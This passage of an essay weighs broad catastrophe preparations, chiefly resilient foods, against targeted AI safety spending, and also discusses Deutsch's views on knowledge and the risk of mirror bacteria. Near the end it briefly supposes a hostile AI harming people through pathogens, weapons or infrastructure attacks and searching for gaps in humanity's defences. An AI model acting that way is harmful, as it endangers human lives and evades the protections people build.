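Resilient foods are the broad measure with the most developed economic case. Crops could fail for years after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, and the world normally stores only some months' supply of food. Storing several years' worth would be extremely expensive and would raise food prices for poor people now. The alternative is to learn to produce food in the dark and cold. Candidates include seaweed, mushrooms grown on wood, sugar made from plant fibre in converted paper mills, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

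Research suggests that some of these could grow quickly. In *Seaweed as a resilient food solution after a nuclear war*, Florian Jehn and colleagues (2024) simulated seaweed farms in tropical oceans. They found that production could reach the equivalent of 45% of humanity's food demand within nine to 14 months, counting seaweed used for animal feed and fuel. The main limit was how fast people could build farms. The simulation assumes they would still have the rope, ships and cooperation to do so.

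David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg and colleagues (2022) compared spending on resilient foods with spending on AI safety in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. They used Monte Carlo models, which repeat a calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The value of a dollar spent on resilient foods depends on the chance of a catastrophe that ruins harvests, the chance that civilisation then collapses for good, and how far preparation would lower that chance. The value of a dollar spent on AI safety depends on the size of the risk and how much extra research would reduce it.

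| Source of the inputs | Chance that food work is the better use of the next dollar | Chance that it still is after $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Partly a survey of risk researchers | about 99% | about 86% |
| One of the paper's authors | about 99% | about 95% |

To reverse the result, the team had to set the three to five most important inputs to their pessimistic ends at the same time. A companion paper from 2021 used the same approach to assess another broad measure, preparing for the loss of electricity and industry. The two sets of inputs gave an 88% and a 50% chance that the 30 millionth dollar spent on this preparation would still be more cost-effective than spending on AI safety, so the result can depend heavily on whose estimates the modellers use.

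The percentages are less reassuring than they look. They cover uncertainty about the inputs but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong, which Denkenberger and colleagues say greatly reduces their confidence. Denkenberger also co-founded an organisation that works on resilient foods. The inputs date from 2022 or earlier, before much of the recent progress in AI.

A rougher calculation shows why the first dollars spent on food can do so much good. It assumes that AI safety receives $1 billion a year, that returns are logarithmic, and that the two fields are equally tractable. The next dollar then does more good on food until the ratio of food spending to AI safety spending matches the ratio of the risks. The table also assumes that all the risk from nuclear war, volcanoes and asteroids comes through famine, which favors food.

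| Estimates | Risk from dangers that block sunlight | Risk from AI | Yearly spending at which food loses its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.08% | 0.38% | about $200 million |
| Experts, extinction (nuclear war only) | 0.55% | 3% | about $180 million |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 0.11% | 10% | about $11 million |

Food research can therefore deserve the next few million dollars even from someone who thinks, as Ord's figures imply, that AI is 90 times as dangerous. This does not come close to showing that food research deserves as much money as AI safety. If nuclear winter turned out to be mild, or survivors could rebuild without help, the amounts would shrink in proportion.

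A newer estimate leaves out the distant future. Stan Pinsent, of the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, counted years of healthy life and concluded that a pilot project for one resilient food would be roughly 14 times as cost-effective as the best global health charities. His estimate still depends on guesses about nuclear war, but not on the most speculative input, the chance that civilisation never recovers.

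### Deutsch on knowledge and wealth

The physicist David Deutsch makes the most general argument for broad protection in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, because anyone who could would already have it. Future dangers and remedies depend on that knowledge, so long-range forecasts of doom are closer to prophecy than to science. Precautions work only against dangers that people have already imagined. Against other dangers, Deutsch thinks the only defence is the ability to solve problems quickly once they appear, which takes knowledge and wealth. By wealth he means the range of physical changes people can bring about. He concludes that slowing progress for the sake of safety is itself dangerous, because it leaves a society less able to deal with dangers it did not foresee.

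Covid-19 vaccines are good evidence for his view. Scientists had spent decades on the underlying techniques, mostly without a coronavirus pandemic in mind. The Oxford team adapted a design it had already tried against MERS. Britain authorised its first vaccine in December 2020, less than 11 months after Chinese researchers published the virus's genome.

The argument is incomplete, because a country can fail to use knowledge it already has. Britain in 2019 was rich and had some of the world's best epidemiologists, and contact tracing was an old technique, but officials failed to apply what they knew. More growth would not by itself have fixed that. Solving problems also takes time and survivors. A vaccine developed in 11 months is a great success against a disease that kills about one in 100 of those infected, but it would come too late for a disease that killed most people in the first three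 months.

Growing knowledge creates dangers too. The process that produces vaccines also produces nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and Bostrom has long argued for speeding up protective technologies relative to harmful ones instead of speeding up everything. Deutsch would answer that nobody can reliably tell in advance which is which. That is sometimes true, but most people could tell that a wastewater monitor is protective and a deadlier virus is harmful. A funder also has a simpler reason not to fund knowledge in general. The world already spends more than $2 trillion a year on research and development, so another $10 million would hardly be noticeable, while the same sum might double spending in a neglected field.

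### Are broad measures too weak?

Critics can object that a measure that helps against many catastrophes does little against the worst one. Seaweed farms, for example, will not stop a hostile AI. This objection matters more if most of the risk comes from a single threat.

Suppose a targeted programme would halve the largest danger, and a broad programme of the same cost would cut every danger by a tenth. The broad programme removes more risk only if the largest danger makes up less than a fifth of the total. AI, the largest danger on published estimates, accounts for about 38% of extinction risk on the superforecasters' figures and 60% of existential risk on Ord's. To match a programme that halved the risk from AI, a broad measure would have to cut all risk by 19% on the superforecasters' figures or 30% on Ord's. No measure in the table above comes close for AI, so the objection is right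 about most of a large budget if those estimates are roughly correct and a programme that could halve AI risk exists.

Many people doubt the second condition, because researchers disagree about how the danger from AI would arise and so about what would reduce it. If the targeted programme had only a one in five chance of halving the risk from AI, and otherwise did nothing, it would reduce that risk by an expected tenth. The broad programme would then be the better choice under any estimates of the risks, because it would reduce the risk from AI by the same amount and also remove a tenth of every other risk.

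Broad measures may also reduce the risk from AI. An AI system would need some means of harming people, and the most discussed are pathogens, weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Better detection of new diseases would make an attack with a pathogen harder, whoever was behind it. But unlike an asteroid, an intelligent opponent would look for gaps in humanity's defences, and closing one route might only lead it to use another. The same monitoring system therefore protects less against a capable AI than against a natural virus.

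### A danger missing from the lists

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria, organisms with reversed molecular handedness, might get past immune systems and have few natural enemies. Some of the scientists had themselves been working towards mirror-image cells. Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try unless research could show convincingly that it was safe.

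Ord's 2020 list and the 2022 forecasting tournament had no separate entry for this risk. Filing it under engineered pathogens would repeat the British mistake. The government's list did have a heading for new infections other than influenza, but the scenario under it assumed a disease like SARS. Similarly, people who plan for engineered pandemics usually imagine a virus that passes from person to person, which masks can block and vaccines can end. An organism that lived in soil and also attacked crops would defeat many of those plans.

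Some broad measures would do better. Stored food and some forms of food production in sealed tanks would still help if harvests failed. Today's equipment for reading unfamiliar genetic material, however, relies on enzymes that would not work on mirror DNA, so even a general detector depends on assumptions about what it will be used to detect.

So far the protection has come from prevention, which cost very little. A few researchers had the time and money to ask where their own field was heading, and colleagues in immunology and ecology checked the answer. They could start before anyone had identified the danger. A funder that supports only work on known dangers will not pay for this kind of research.
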